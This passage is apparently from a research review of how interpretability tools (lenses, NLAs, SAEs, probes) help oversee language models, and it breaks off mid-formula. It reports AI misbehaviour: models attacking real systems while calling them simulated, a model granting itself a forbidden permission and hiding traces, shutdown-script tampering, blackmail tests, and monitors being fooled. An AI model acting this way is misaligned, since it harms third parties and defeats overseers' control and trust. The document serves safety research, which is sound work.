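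The method failed on GPT-2, a much smaller model. *J-Lens*, an attempted replication, found that the J-lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did in all 11 layers tested, even when fitted on 150 sequences instead of 30. Gurnee and colleagues studied large commercial models and say they don't know whether smaller ones have a comparable workspace. The J-lens is also worse than the logit lens at predicting Claude's next word, which they attribute to its showing intermediate steps. But on GPT-2 it did badly even on a task where, in theory, it should have had the advantage.

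Some of the noise comes from the averaging. *R-Lens* changes how errors pass backwards through the network when researchers compute the Jacobians. It reports clearer readouts in early layers and some relevant concepts that the J-lens missed. In October 2026, Anthropic described the J++ lens, which makes two further changes. It groups each layer's activations into clusters, fits a separate Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights. These weights mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. The J++ lens also filters out spurious words. It showed intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens, though Anthropic calls the result preliminary.

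### How natural language autoencoders work

All these lenses produce lists of single tokens, whereas NLAs produce sentences. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, built each NLA from two language models that start as copies of the model under study. The first, the verbalizer, receives an activation in place of one word of its prompt and writes an explanation of under 500 tokens. The second, the reconstructor, receives only that explanation and tries to rebuild the activation. Training reduces the average value of

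‖h − R(z)‖²

where h is the activation, z is the explanation, and R(z) is the reconstructor's output. An SAE has a similar aim, but must pass the information through a list of feature strengths instead of a text. The reconstructor learns by ordinary training on pairs of explanations and activations. The verbalizer learns by reinforcement: it tries out explanations, and training makes it more likely to write those that led to a good reconstruction.

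Language models aren't trained to take a middle-layer activation in place of a word, so the verbalizer wrote nonsense at first. The team therefore cut passages off at random points and had Claude Opus 4.5 summarize what a language model would be "thinking about" there. They trained the verbalizer to write these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor to produce the activations from the summaries. After this initial training, the NLAs explained 30 to 40% of the variance in the activations, and reinforcement learning raised this to between 60 and 80%.

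The loss doesn't reward an explanation for being true or even readable. In early experiments without the summaries, some runs produced garbled text while their reconstructions improved. The two models could also develop a private code that looks like ordinary English. To check for this, the team paraphrased explanations, shuffled their points and translated them into French. The reconstructions got only slightly worse, so most of the information was in the ordinary meaning of the text.

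The team acknowledges that the summaries could also introduce a bias. They are one model's guesses about what another is thinking, so a verbalizer could learn to write merely plausible thoughts for a given kind of text. Reinforcement learning corrects such a guess only if the guess makes the reconstruction worse.

### Checking explanations against behaviour

As a first test, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to the couplet about a carrot and a starving rabbit. At the end of the first line, the explanation for Opus 4.6 mentioned a plan to end the next line with "rabbit". The team changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" in this explanation. They ran both versions through the reconstructor and added the difference between the results to the model's activation at the line break.

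The model changed its rhyme to "mouse" or "house" about half the time, and some of those lines were odd, such as one ending "a mouse in a house of a cat". The edited explanation contained the word "mouse", so the edit might have made that word more likely without changing a plan.

A second experiment avoids this problem. The team asked Opus 4.6 for an odd number, but its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones. The model usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward. The team then edited the explanations so that even numbers brought a penalty, and the model gave odd numbers more often than it did when steered in a random direction. The edit named no number, so it seems to have changed how the model represented the reward. But the behaviour depended on small details of the prompt, and the team couldn't reproduce it through Claude's public interface.

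NLAs also led the team to a previously unknown cause of a problem in early versions of Opus 4.6, which sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case, the model replied in Russian to a distressed user who mentioned vodka. The NLA explanations mentioned Russian well before the word "vodka" appeared, and the model still replied in Russian when the team replaced "vodka" with "champagne". In five such conversations, each with a different language, the explanations repeatedly mentioned the language the model would later use and hardly mentioned any others.

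The model seemed fixed on the idea that the user's first language wasn't English. The team suspected faulty training examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the response in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples. This strongly supports the explanations, because the examples existed independently of the NLA and the team hadn't known to look for them.

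### Evaluation awareness without ground truth

Nobody can directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, so no comparable check exists for that belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed conditions that should make the belief more or less likely, then checked whether the NLA readings changed in the same direction. For each conversation, they read explanations at 50 random tokens of the model's responses and counted the conversation as showing awareness if any explanation described the situation as a test.

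They made three comparisons using Opus 4.6:

- They compared tests with real use. The NLA flagged 2 of 50 real coding sessions, both of which were about designing evaluations. It flagged more than 5% of conversations in 10 of 16 tests, and in seven of those tests the model never mentioned being tested.
- They steered the model towards or away from representing a test. In all six tests, the readings rose or fell as expected.
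- They had Claude rewrite the prompts of 11 tests to be more realistic. The readings fell or stayed the same in every case, though several of the differences were small enough to be chance.

These results show that the readings respond to something related to evaluation awareness. They don't show that a reading of 20% means the model believes it is in a test 20% of the time. Counting more than 50 tokens would also give higher figures. The readings can also miss awareness that the model states openly. In one blackmail test, the NLA flagged fewer conversations than the number in which the model stated its awareness, and explanations for tokens next to such a statement didn't mention a test.

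### Confabulation

NLA explanations often include false details, called confabulations. For example, the explanation for a passage about Korean historical records named the *Joseon Wangjo Sillok*, a chronicle the passage never mentions. Training may not remove such details because they still help the reconstructor, since the name of a Korean chronicle indicates that the text is about Korean history. Consistent with this, removing false claims related to the text harmed the reconstruction more than removing unrelated false claims. Removing true claims did the most harm, but the differences were too noisy to identify which claims were false.

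The team found that claims about a text's theme were true more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated in the explanations for nearby tokens were true more often than those that appeared once. They therefore read the explanations for themes and give more weight to repeated claims. The rate of false claims stayed roughly the same throughout training, so more training may not reduce it.

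The rule about repetition has limits. Nearby activations share most of their context, and the same verbalizer describes them all, so a mistake it tends to make could also recur. The team could test the rule only on claims about the input text, which anyone can check, but overseers want to apply it to claims about what the model believes or intends.

Activation oracles, the supervised forerunners of NLAs, have this problem in another form. An activation oracle is a language model that answers questions about an activation, such as "Is the model aware it is being evaluated?" Researchers train it on cases where they know the answer. This lets them ask about what interests them, but the oracle could learn to give the answer a person would expect, which is the difficulty *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* describes.

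The question can also influence what an oracle makes up. One of the team's oracles gave a made-up reason involving memorable brand names when asked about a conversation on bypassing electronic locks. Rewording a question changed the oracles' scores by up to 10%. NLAs are not asked questions, so an NLA's mention of Russian is stronger evidence that the model is thinking about Russian than an oracle's "yes" when asked whether it is.

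### Do they report reasoning or only content?

The J-lens mostly shows which concepts a model is processing. In a blackmail test with Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues found "leverage", "threat" and "survival" in the lens as the model read about an executive's affair and his plan to shut the model down. Just before the model's turn, the lens also showed "threatening" and "murder". But the model didn't attempt blackmail in any of 180 runs, so these words don't show that it was planning to.

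The lens also showed "fake" and "fictional". When the team removed the directions for such words, the model wrote that the scenario was a test in 3% of runs instead of 71%, and attempted blackmail in 13 of the 180 runs. This suggests that recognizing the test had restrained it in some cases. But the reviewer points out that removing the directions may only have stopped the model from writing words such as "test", which would change what it wrote next. The reviewer still expects some of the effect to be real, because the original model didn't blackmail even in the runs where it never mentioned a test.

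A word in the lens may not reflect something the model is working on. A concept appeared more often when a model was told to ignore it than when the model was given no instruction, and mentioning the concept could have almost as much effect as asking the model to focus on it. The lens also doesn't show how the words it displays relate to each other, a limit that Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge and that Dawlah and colleagues tested.

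Occasionally a word names a procedure. According to *Towards Surfacing Model Algorithms with Meta-Tokens*, "gcd", for greatest common divisor, appears in the lens when a model looks for the least common multiple of two numbers. One way to find it is to multiply the numbers and divide by their greatest common divisor, which for 27 and 90 is 9:

27 × 90 / 9 = 270

When the researchers replaced the 9 with a 3, the model answered 810, which is what the formula gives with 3. This is good evidence that the model was using the formula, but people had to supply the formula to interpret the word.

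NLAs can express more, including roles and purposes. When Claude Mythos Preview used a macro against its instructions and set a flag to indicate that it hadn't, the NLA described the flag as a way to mislead a grader. If this description is right, an overseer can use it to learn what the model was trying to do. But nobody has measured how often NLAs confabulate when they describe purposes.

Even a true explanation doesn't show how the model reached its conclusion. In another case, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave Opus 4.6 a tool that returned 492 for a sum whose answer is 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. NLA explanations suggested that it had worked out 491 beforehand. The team used an attribution graph to check whether this caused the answer, and found that the earlier result had more influence than the tool's. The explanations also mentioned deception,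 but only where the model gave its answer, so the team inferred that the model had noticed the conflict rather than planned to deceive anyone.

### Reasoning that never takes verbal form

The J-lens may miss some reasoning, even though the other parts of the activation had almost no effect by themselves on the two-step questions. Researchers built those tests around middle steps that a single word can name. A concept without a one-token name may appear as several separate words, such as "prompt" and "injection", or not appear clearly at all. The noisy early layers may also hold reasoning that the lens can't read.

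Repeated training could also hide reasoning from the lens. The model tracked the length of a line without any numbers appearing in the lens, and Gurnee and colleagues warn that a misaligned behaviour might likewise become automatic if training reinforced it often enough. The lens would then be most useful while a model was still working out how to deceive people, before deception became automatic.

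Dehaene and Naccache note that Claude incorrectly describes how it adds numbers. They suspect that the J-space has a similar limit, though they say the evidence is still thin. If they are right, a method based on what a model can put into words could miss the process that produced the model's answer.

NLAs can produce more than single words, but they can describe only what the verbalizer can put into language. For example, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that a model may be unable to describe a hidden trigger trained into it, even when other methods can detect the trigger. An NLA also reads only one layer, and a score of 0.6 to 0.8 leaves 20 to 40% of the variance unexplained. NLAs are also slow. They write about 500 tokens for each activation, so the team considers reading every token impractical for texts longer than about 10,000 tokens.

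Both methods may be harder to apply to models that reason for longer in vectors before writing anything. According to the review, tools like the J-lens should be even more useful for these models, but heavy training on that kind of reasoning could move a model's representations away from directions that match human words.

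## Has reading features helped anyone oversee a model?

A method that misses concepts or produces false details can still help an overseer if it works better than the simpler method they would otherwise use. Since 2025, researchers have compared interpretability with simpler methods on practical tasks. The simpler methods usually did better when people could already define what they were looking for. Interpretability has been more useful for suggesting causes nobody had thought of, and for changing what a model represents to see how it behaves.

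### Detecting harmful requests

Google DeepMind's interpretability team had put much of its effort into sparse autoencoders (SAEs) before it tested them on a task that people cared about for reasons other than interpretability. *Negative Results for SAEs on Downstream Tasks* (Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, 2025) describes how well SAEs helped detect harmful intent in users' prompts, including prompts unlike those in the training data.

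The team thought SAEs might have an advantage on the unfamiliar prompts. An ordinary linear probe can use every number in an activation, so it may learn accidental differences between the harmful and harmless training examples. A probe limited to a few SAE features is less likely to do this. If those features match the model's own concepts, the probe should depend on the relevant ones.

The researchers used one layer of Gemma 2 9B and about 4,000 training prompts. Some harmful requests came with a jailbreak, text meant to get around a model's safeguards. Some harmless prompts quoted a harmful request but asked only for its word count. The final test used 3,850 prompts from other sources, with jailbreaks that the probes hadn't been trained on and different harmless tasks, such as repeating a harmful request in capitals.

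The ordinary probe was nearly perfect, even on the unfamiliar prompts. A single SAE feature couldn't separate even the training prompts. A probe with about 20 features could, and it also worked on new prompts of the same kind. But it did clearly worse on the unfamiliar ones. Training the SAE further on chat conversations closed only about half the gap.

The team also trained a linear probe on the activations as the SAE rebuilt them, and this probe did significantly worse on unfamiliar prompts too. If e is the part of an activation x that the SAE fails to rebuild, a probe with direction w reads

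w · x̂ = w · x − w · e

so it loses any of the signal that lies in e. An activation in this model has 3,584 numbers. If the variation were spread evenly, one direction would account for about 0.03% of it, so an SAE could have an excellent reconstruction score and still lose the direction that an overseer needs.

The SAE did help in one way. Smith and colleagues learned from its features that the harmful and harmless prompts differed in formatting, such as how often they ended in brackets, and removed these differences. Otherwise the ordinary probe might have learned to detect brackets, so the comparison slightly understates what SAEs contributed. However, they think they could plausibly have found the problem without an SAE.

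Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues (2025) made a wider comparison in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, using 113 classification tasks and four conditions in which SAEs might help: few training examples, very unequal classes, wrong labels, and test data unlike the training data. For each task they chose the probe that did best on held-out examples, first from a set of ordinary methods and then from the same set with SAE probes added. If SAEs supplied something the other methods lacked, adding them should have improved the final scores, but on average it made no real difference.

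Sam Marks, a researcher at Anthropic, disputes what the DeepMind experiment shows. Marks argues that even if an SAE split activations perfectly into human concepts, a probe limited to a few of those concepts might generalize no better than an ordinary probe. In Marks's view, the experiment tested whether classifiers generalize better when they depend on few concepts, and in this case they did not.

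A commenter on the DeepMind post also suggested that the model may use a concept that is close to harmful intent but covers slightly different cases. An SAE that found the model's own concept would then do worse than a probe trained on the researchers' concept. The commenter thought it would be fairer to test whether researchers can use the features to predict what the model will do, such as whether it will refuse. Neel Nanda, who leads the DeepMind team, still sees the size of the gap as evidence against SAEs. Overseers need to detect harmful intent as people define it, whether or not the model has a single concept for it.

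The ordinary probe succeeded by using a signal that correlated with harmful intent, without anyone having to explain how the model reasoned about the request. Marks doesn't count such a probe as interpretability when people use it only as a classifier and never examine the direction it found. But it does read a model's internals, and it takes little enough compute for everyday use. Google has since deployed probes to detect misuse of Gemini, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes for Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026). The team had to redesign the probes because versions trained on short inputs failed on long ones.

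Training a probe takes labelled examples, which overseers may not have. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, tested whether single neurons could detect harmful text without labelled examples. They chose neurons by the passages that activate them, their automated descriptions, and the words the neurons make more likely. These neurons generally did better than searching for keywords or similar text, but usually worse than classifiers trained on labelled examples. An overseer could therefore use a well-chosen neuron as a first detector for a new kind of misuse, then replace it with a trained classifier after collecting examples. The neurons could also steer models about as well as trained methods.

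### Discovering concepts and removing them

In *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts, Not to Act on Known Concepts*, Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025) argue that the mixed results fit a pattern, with SAEs giving disappointing results when researchers wanted to detect or steer something they could already name, and good results when they didn't know what to look for. In the second case researchers can't train a probe, because a probe needs examples of what it should find.

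By this argument, SAEs can lose to a probe and still be useful to an auditor, but they may not be the best tool for discovery. The brackets in the DeepMind data were a discovery of this kind, but Kantamneni and colleagues found that ordinary probes could reveal similar flaws in datasets. SAEs used for discovery also need to be compared with other methods, such as reading the data, searching it, or asking a language model to suggest what is wrong.

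Marks thinks discovering unexpected problems accounts for only about 35% of interpretability's expected value. He thinks most of the rest comes from cases where people know what they want to remove from a model's thinking but have no data that isolate it. His example is a classifier that sorts short biographies by profession. In its training data, every professor was a man and every nurse a woman, so it learned to rely on gender. Marks and his colleagues read the labels of the SAE features the classifier used and removed the features related to gender. The classifier then relied less on gender, even though they had no examples of female professors or male nurses to train it on.

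Deleting gendered words from the biographies later turned out to work well too. Marks accepts that the task was easier than he had thought, which makes him less confident that the method will work on harder ones. He still thinks it could help where no such shortcut exists. One example is an AI that might report either what it believes or what a person would believe, the problem described in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*. Another participant in the discussion doubted that such cases will be common, because researchers who have the resources for a large interpretability project could put the same effort into creating the missing data.

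This use works only if the features are labeled correctly and affect the classifier's output. Removing a feature that merely correlates with gender might change nothing. But nobody has to trace how the classifier gets from a biography to a profession.

### Finding a planted objective

Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested discovery more directly in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They gave a model the hidden goal of pleasing reward models, the models that score answers during training, and challenged other teams to find it. The researchers first trained their model on invented documents describing 52 biases of reward models, such as a preference for recipes that contain chocolate, and then trained it to exploit most of them.

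The model then exploited biases that the second stage had left out. This suggests that it had learned a general aim, since separate habits wouldn't explain why it added things it hadn't been trained to add, such as chocolate.

Four teams investigated the model without being told its goal. The three teams with access to the model's weights and training data found the goal. The fourth could only prompt the model and read its answers, and it failed. The successful teams used SAEs, but they also studied the model's behaviour and searched its training data, so their success doesn't show how much the SAEs contributed.

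Further analysis found that semantic search, which retrieves passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a strong baseline because it could find the documents about reward models in the training data. Marks concludes that training data are easier to understand without interpretability than he had realized. An auditor with the data and a good search tool may therefore gain little from an SAE. But an outside auditor often can't access the training data, and a model might develop a goal that no document describes.

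Fraser-Taliente and colleagues returned to this model in 2026 with AI agents as the auditors. Agents that could use a natural language autoencoder (NLA), which turns activations into text, were better at finding the root cause of the model's misalignment than agents with the baseline tools. They could succeed without the model's training data, and the researchers hadn't trained the NLA on that data either. This is better evidence for interpretability than the human contest, because an auditor without the training data can't search it for the answer.

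The agents' task may still be easier than finding a goal that developed by accident. The model learned its objective from documents that state it in plain English, so it may represent that objective in a form that an NLA can easily put into words. A model might not represent a goal that emerged from rewards alone in this way.

Shone and Dunlap tried a wider range of planted behaviours. Some of their models had been given a backdoor, a behaviour that appears only after a certain trigger. Others had picked up a trait from training data that seemed unrelated to it. Shone and Dunlap compared each neuron in these models with the same neuron in the original model. The comparison helped an auditor find the hidden behaviours, but it requires a copy of the model from before the extra training.

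They also studied public models whose developers had used "unlearning", training meant to make a model forget hazardous cybersecurity knowledge. Most of the methods they tested appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, through mechanisms that resemble a backdoor. Someone who only asked these models questions could conclude that the knowledge was gone. To judge whether it was, an overseer needs to know something about how the model produces a wrong answer, so this use depends more than most on explaining the model's reasoning.

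An auditor can find a hidden objective by starting from a rough lead, such as repeated mentions of reward models, and checking it against the model's behaviour. The resulting diagnosis, that the model aims for high scores from reward models, is an explanation because it predicts biases that nobody has tested yet. But the tool that supplied the lead didn't have to show how the model reasoned from that objective to adding chocolate to recipes.

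### Testing a model that suspects a test

In alignment tests before its September 2025 release, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than its predecessors, but its responses often included remarks that it seemed to be in a test. Its good results could therefore have come from good values, from behaving better when a situation looked like a test, or from both.

Anthropic's researchers looked for directions in the activations that represented recognising a test, and subtracted them while the model ran. Measured misalignment then rose from 0% to about 8%. Evidently, some of the model's good behaviour had depended on representing the situation as a test, though most had not. Similarly, the same model attempted blackmail in 7% of runs after Gurnee and colleagues removed directions for words such as "fake".

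The 8% is not an estimate of how often the model would misbehave in real use. It could be too low if the subtraction left some awareness of the test, and too high if the subtraction also removed something else, such as a general wariness of suspicious requests.

Even so, this is among the strongest cases for reading a model's internals, because the obvious alternatives are weak. Researchers can tell a model that a scenario is real, but they could say the same during a test, so the statement is weak evidence. They can also make the scenario more realistic, but they may miss a detail that reveals it as a test. Nanda opened *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about his team's change of strategy, with this example.

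The experiment needed a direction that affected the model's behaviour, not just one that correlated with it, but it didn't need to explain how suspecting a test led the model to behave well. This limits what developers can learn from the result. The model might have behaved well because it thought someone would see the outcome, or because it thought a fictional victim wasn't worth blackmailing. The first reason would be much more worrying.

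### Tracing misalignment to a persona

A model trained on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code or wrong medical advice, sometimes becomes malicious on unrelated subjects too. Researchers call this emergent misalignment. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), OpenAI's Miles Wang, Tom Dupré la Tour and colleagues looked for its cause.

They ran GPT-4o on the same prompts before and after the bad training and used an SAE to see which features had become more active. They then steered with those features. The feature with the strongest effect on misalignment responded, in ordinary text, mostly to quotations from morally dubious characters, so they called it the "toxic persona" feature. Raising it in the original model produced misaligned answers, and lowering it in the misaligned models improved their answers.

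This plausibly explains why training a model on wrong advice about cars or medicine would change its behaviour elsewhere. The model had already learned from its original training text what kind of character gives harmful advice, and the new training strengthened that character as a whole. Comparing features revealed the concept without anyone having to guess it in advance. Some misaligned reasoning models also described themselves in their chains of thought as having a "bad boy" persona, which was a hint available without reading activations.

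The feature could also give an early warning of misalignment. In some training mixtures with a small share of bad advice, it became more active before the standard test detected any misaligned answers. The feature only needs to correlate with misalignment to be useful in this way, because developers who see it become more active can then inspect their data.

Further training on a few hundred good examples restored the model's alignment without using any features. Steering would have an advantage over this ordinary retraining only if retraining failed or had unwanted effects. The feature was mainly useful for explaining why the misalignment had spread. That explains how training generalized, but it doesn't describe the steps by which the model arrived at any one malicious answer.

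NLA readings were similarly useful when Opus 4.6 answered English prompts in Russian: they supplied a lead, and the faulty training data confirmed it.

### Investigating real incidents

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of misbehaviour that nobody had planted. In four incidents, Claude models had broken into real computer systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the prompts, the models had no internet access, but a mistake in the setup had left them connected.

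In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 published a malicious package on PyPI, a public site that supplies most Python software. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model entered a security company's database using credentials that one of them had leaked. Throughout, its chain of thought repeatedly described the internet as simulated.

In July Anthropic had concluded from such statements that the models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed these were part of the simulation. In September it said that it should have avoided such strong claims based only on what Claude said it believed. The investigators now had to find out whether the model had been honestly confused or had talked itself into a convenient view. Their most informative results came from changing the text that the model read:

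| Test on Mythos 5 | Result |
|---|---|
| Show fresh copies of the model each piece of evidence separately | They judged 79% of it to come from real systems |
| Count how often the original chain of thought clearly did so | About 1% of actions |
| Add signs of the real internet just before the upload decision | The model said the target might be real in 88% of reruns, up from 11%, but acted outside the exercise about as often |
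| State outright that the host is on the public internet | It stopped trying to upload the package by the original route, though in 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated way to do it |

These results suggest that the model could recognize the evidence but interpreted it in a biased way once it had chosen a plan. They don't show whether the model privately doubted its own statements, which interpretability was meant to determine.

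The investigators used an NLA and the template lens, or T-lens, which measures how closely an activation resembles the average activation that comes before a given word. In sentences where the model described the environment as simulated without using words of uncertainty such as "probably", the T-lens detected such words in the activations at 11.6% of tokens, compared with 8.2% in similar control text.

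The figure from the NLA was larger. The model's reasoning called the environment simulated before 234 actions, and for 44 of these (19%), the NLA's explanations indicated that the environment was real. To interpret the 19%, we would need to know how often an NLA writes "real" about a simulated environment. In one example, the model wrote that it was at a simulated checkout on the payment service Stripe, and the NLA described a real Stripe checkout page. That description might reflect a hidden belief that the checkout was real, or only that the page had loaded properly.

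The team also applied the NLA to 2,430 answers in which Mythos 5 told a questioner that its actions were harmless and its environment simulated. In 103 of them (4%), the NLA repeatedly described the model as rationalizing, for instance as building a justification for continuing. Anthropic points out that this may be benign, because the model was writing an argument that its situation was simulated and the NLA may just have described that text.

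A second model, an internal research model, attacked outside systems after its assigned target had shut down. When the investigators asked whether it would continue if it knew that its target was real, it often said no and then carried on with the task. The NLA showed a stable sign of rationalization in 10 of 210 such answers, and no reliable sign in answers where the model accepted that the targets were real and stopped. This comparison is limited because when the model stopped, it gave no argument for continuing that an NLA could have described as a rationalization.

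Anthropic judged that the internal evidence "weakly" suggested a mismatch between what the models wrote and what they represented. It placed more trust in the chain of thought and in the models' answers to questions, because researchers have the most experience interpreting these. The investigation needed an explanation of reasoning more than any other use described here, since the models' actions were already known and only their reasons were in doubt. Interpretability also gave a less certain answer in this investigation than in the other uses.

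The same incident shows why Anthropic would want such evidence anyway. When the company ran its newer monitors on the old transcripts, the offline monitors that read the chain of thought missed the Mythos 5 attack, because the model's reasoning led them to judge that nothing real was at stake. Reading the model's activations might have provided evidence against that reasoning. Other defences might have made this unnecessary, since Anthropic found that its new live monitors reliably catch such behaviour and that the cybersecurity classifiers for its released model, Claude Fable 5, would have blocked the attack.

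A month later Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) examined another case. The UK AI Security Institute had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access for a hacking exercise, with the usual cyber safeguards switched off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations.

Internal readings were clearer in an incident with the earlier Claude Mythos Preview. The news site Transformer's *Claude Mythos knows when it's breaking the rules* describes how the model added code to a file to give itself a permission it shouldn't have had, then removed the traces and called this innocent tidying. Features for "concealment" and "strategic manipulation" were active, and a tool that turns activations into text labelled the action a "cleanup to avoid detection". The two methods have different weaknesses, so their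 agreement with each other and with the suspicious act made deliberate concealment more likely than tidying. Agreement alone doesn't show that the represented motive caused the act.

### Google DeepMind's change of strategy

After its experiments with harmful prompts, the DeepMind team gave SAE research a lower priority. Nanda explained that the team had also considered failures on other practical tasks, the many technical faults researchers had found in SAEs, and how narrow or contrived most of the successes seemed. The team still considered SAEs useful for investigating mysterious behaviour.

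In December 2025 the team announced a broader change in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025), from trying to reverse-engineer networks to solving problems that stand in the way of safe advanced AI. They were disappointed by the progress of ambitious reverse-engineering, including their own work. Most existing techniques also struggled with the behaviours that now mattered, which involve large models acting in complex environments and reasoning at length.

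To avoid fooling themselves, they proposed tying each project to a "proxy task" that gives measurable feedback. One was to find the hidden goal of a model trained to have one. Another was to stop emergent misalignment without changing the training data, which rules out the easy fix of adding good examples. A third was to predict which changes to a prompt would stop an unwanted behaviour. This third task tests an explanation by its predictions, so a pragmatic programme can still reward understanding.

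The team also accepts simple methods when they work. Earlier in 2025, Rajamanoharan and Nanda investigated why Gemini 2.5 Pro tampered with a script about to shut it down. They read its chain of thought and reworded its instructions. The model was trying to finish its assigned tasks, and it stopped interfering once the prompt said that allowing the shutdown took priority. They could distinguish confusion from a drive for self-preservation without using the model's activations.

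Some researchers think the team drew the wrong lesson. Leo Gao sought a full understanding of networks partly because a task that measures usefulness today can't show when a safety method will stop working. One researcher replied to the DeepMind post on SAEs that comparing them with trained probes misses their purpose, because only learning without labels can discover anything new.

Marks, by contrast, never expected complete and exact explanations to be much more valuable than vague ones. He thinks that if interpretability will ever be useful, vague explanations should be useful already. He therefore welcomed practical tests, but thought researchers had often chosen tasks where interpretability had no particular advantage. He also argued that when a method from outside interpretability performs best, people should lower their hopes for the whole field, not only for SAEs.

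Much of this dispute depends on whether the baselines will stay strong. The Gemini investigation worked because the model wrote down what it was trying to do. A member of the DeepMind team conceded in the same discussion that such methods answer many questions about models today but may not always, and gave this as a reason to continue with interpretability.

### Anthropic's change of priorities

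Anthropic's interpretability team, which had done the most to promote the goal of fully reverse-engineering networks, announced its own change in priorities on 3 December 2026. According to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), the team now gives more weight to work that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. It wants to detect misalignment that models don't put into words and find the root causes of unwanted behaviour. It also continues basic research on how models think and generalize.

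The two laboratories have similar programmes for different reasons. DeepMind's team emphasized how little the ambitious work had delivered, while Lindsey emphasizes how much developers now need the tools, because newer models can solve more problems without writing down their reasoning, and some have attacked real systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. If overseers can learn less from the chain of thought, a method that is now less useful than reading it could become the best available.

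That argument supports more research on internal readings, but needing a method doesn't show that it works. Lindsey writes that investigations often depend on what a model was "thinking" when it acted. In the incidents that Anthropic assessed in September, its investigators found their interpretability results inconclusive on that question.

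## What evidence would justify relying on these methods for more capable systems?

Anthropic's investigators couldn't settle whether Mythos 5 privately doubted its own statements, partly because they had no independent record of what it believed. Overseers of more capable models will have the same problem. Before relying on readings of a model's internals, they need to know how often these are right, which researchers can measure only in cases where they already know the right answer.

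### Knowing when a model is deceiving

Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025) argue in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that nobody yet has the examples needed to test a deception detector properly. They focus on strategic deception, in which a system tries to give someone a false belief in order to achieve something. To score a detector, researchers need examples of both strategic deception and honesty that they can label confidently.

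Researchers can easily get a model to mislead someone, but establishing why it did so is hard. Smith and colleagues borrow a scale of deception from the study of animals. A stick insect misleads predators just by its shape. A dog that whines at the door when it only wants to play may have learned that whining gets the door opened, without thinking about what its owner believes. A poker player bluffs because of what the bluff will make an opponent think. If the dog keeps whining when its owner is plainly sceptical, that suggests the whining is a habit.

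The same doubt arises with language models. In one experiment, researchers rewarded a model for favouring loan applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The model learned to summarize the other applicants more critically. This fooled the monitor, but Smith and colleagues think the narrow training more likely gave the model a habit of describing some nationalities harshly than a plan to deceive.

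Role-play makes labelling even harder. MASK, a benchmark for honesty, includes a prompt that casts the model as a secret service agent hiding a security incident from the President. Gemini 2.5 Pro told the President that everything was secure, but it also described itself snapping to attention, as if it were writing a novel. An author isn't lying when a character lies, so the model's false statement may not be a lie either. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who would be most likely to write such prompts, it often named an AI safety researcher, an answer it rarely gave for prompts from real users. Telling it to stop role-playing almost always made it identify itself as Gemini again.

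Researchers also often label an answer as a lie because the model said something different in another conversation. This assumes that the model believes the same thing in both. When a prompt told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, Smith and colleagues found it very difficult to persuade it otherwise. They think the prompt may have changed what the model believed about itself, in which case its claim to be Qwen was sincere.

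These doubts affect some impressive results. According to a commenter on a 2025 post by Neel Nanda, a probe from Apollo Research detected strategic deception with 95 to 99% accuracy. In one scenario from that line of research, the model plays a trading bot called Alpha, which can trade on an illegal tip and then lie to its boss. A probe could score well on this scenario whether it detects an intention to deceive or a story about deceit.

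### Why planted flaws don't settle it

Researchers can test detectors on models with planted flaws because they know what they trained those models to do. But this training changes a model's behavior and may leave its beliefs unchanged. A model trained to give wrong answers after a trigger phrase may have learned only an automatic response to that phrase. A detector that catches this response may still miss a plan to mislead someone, because the two may have little in common internally.

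Researchers can instead try to plant a belief by training the model on invented documents. This sometimes fails, especially if the belief is implausible. To find out whether it worked, they have to question the model and watch how it behaves, as they would with any other model. If they have also trained it to hide the belief, they can't rely on its answers to check. Smith and colleagues see more promise in beliefs that affect other behaviour. For example, researchers have trained models to assume that the user is a man or a woman without revealing the assumption, and it still influences the models' answers to other questions.

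Many models trained to lie are also too easy to catch, because they confess when asked whether they just lied. A more capable model with something to gain from the lie would probably keep lying.

Another option is to test a detector on cases in which a model writes in its chain of thought that it intends to deceive. Smith and colleagues consider it sound to label such cases as deceptive for current models. But a detector could then get a perfect score just by recognizing text about deceiving, because every deceptive example would contain it. It might still miss a model that deceives without writing about it, which is the kind overseers most need internal readings to catch.

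Agents that act in computer systems provide better evidence. People can often infer what an animal believes from what it does because they know roughly what it wants, such as food or safety, but a language model's beliefs and goals are both uncertain. An action that contradicts the model's own account reduces this uncertainty. For example, Claude Mythos Preview gave itself a forbidden permission, removed the traces and called this tidying. But there are few cases like this, and some remain ambiguous even after a long investigation.

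Detectors developed on simple deception may also work on strategic deception. Smith and colleagues don't rule this out, but they object that nobody can currently test it, and a developer would need such a test before taking a costly step, such as withdrawing a model, based on a detector's reading.

### How many cases would be enough?

Suppose that researchers do collect 300 confirmed cases of deception, and a detector catches them all. Its true miss rate could still be above zero. If the miss rate is p, the chance of seeing no misses in n independent cases is

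(1 − p)ⁿ

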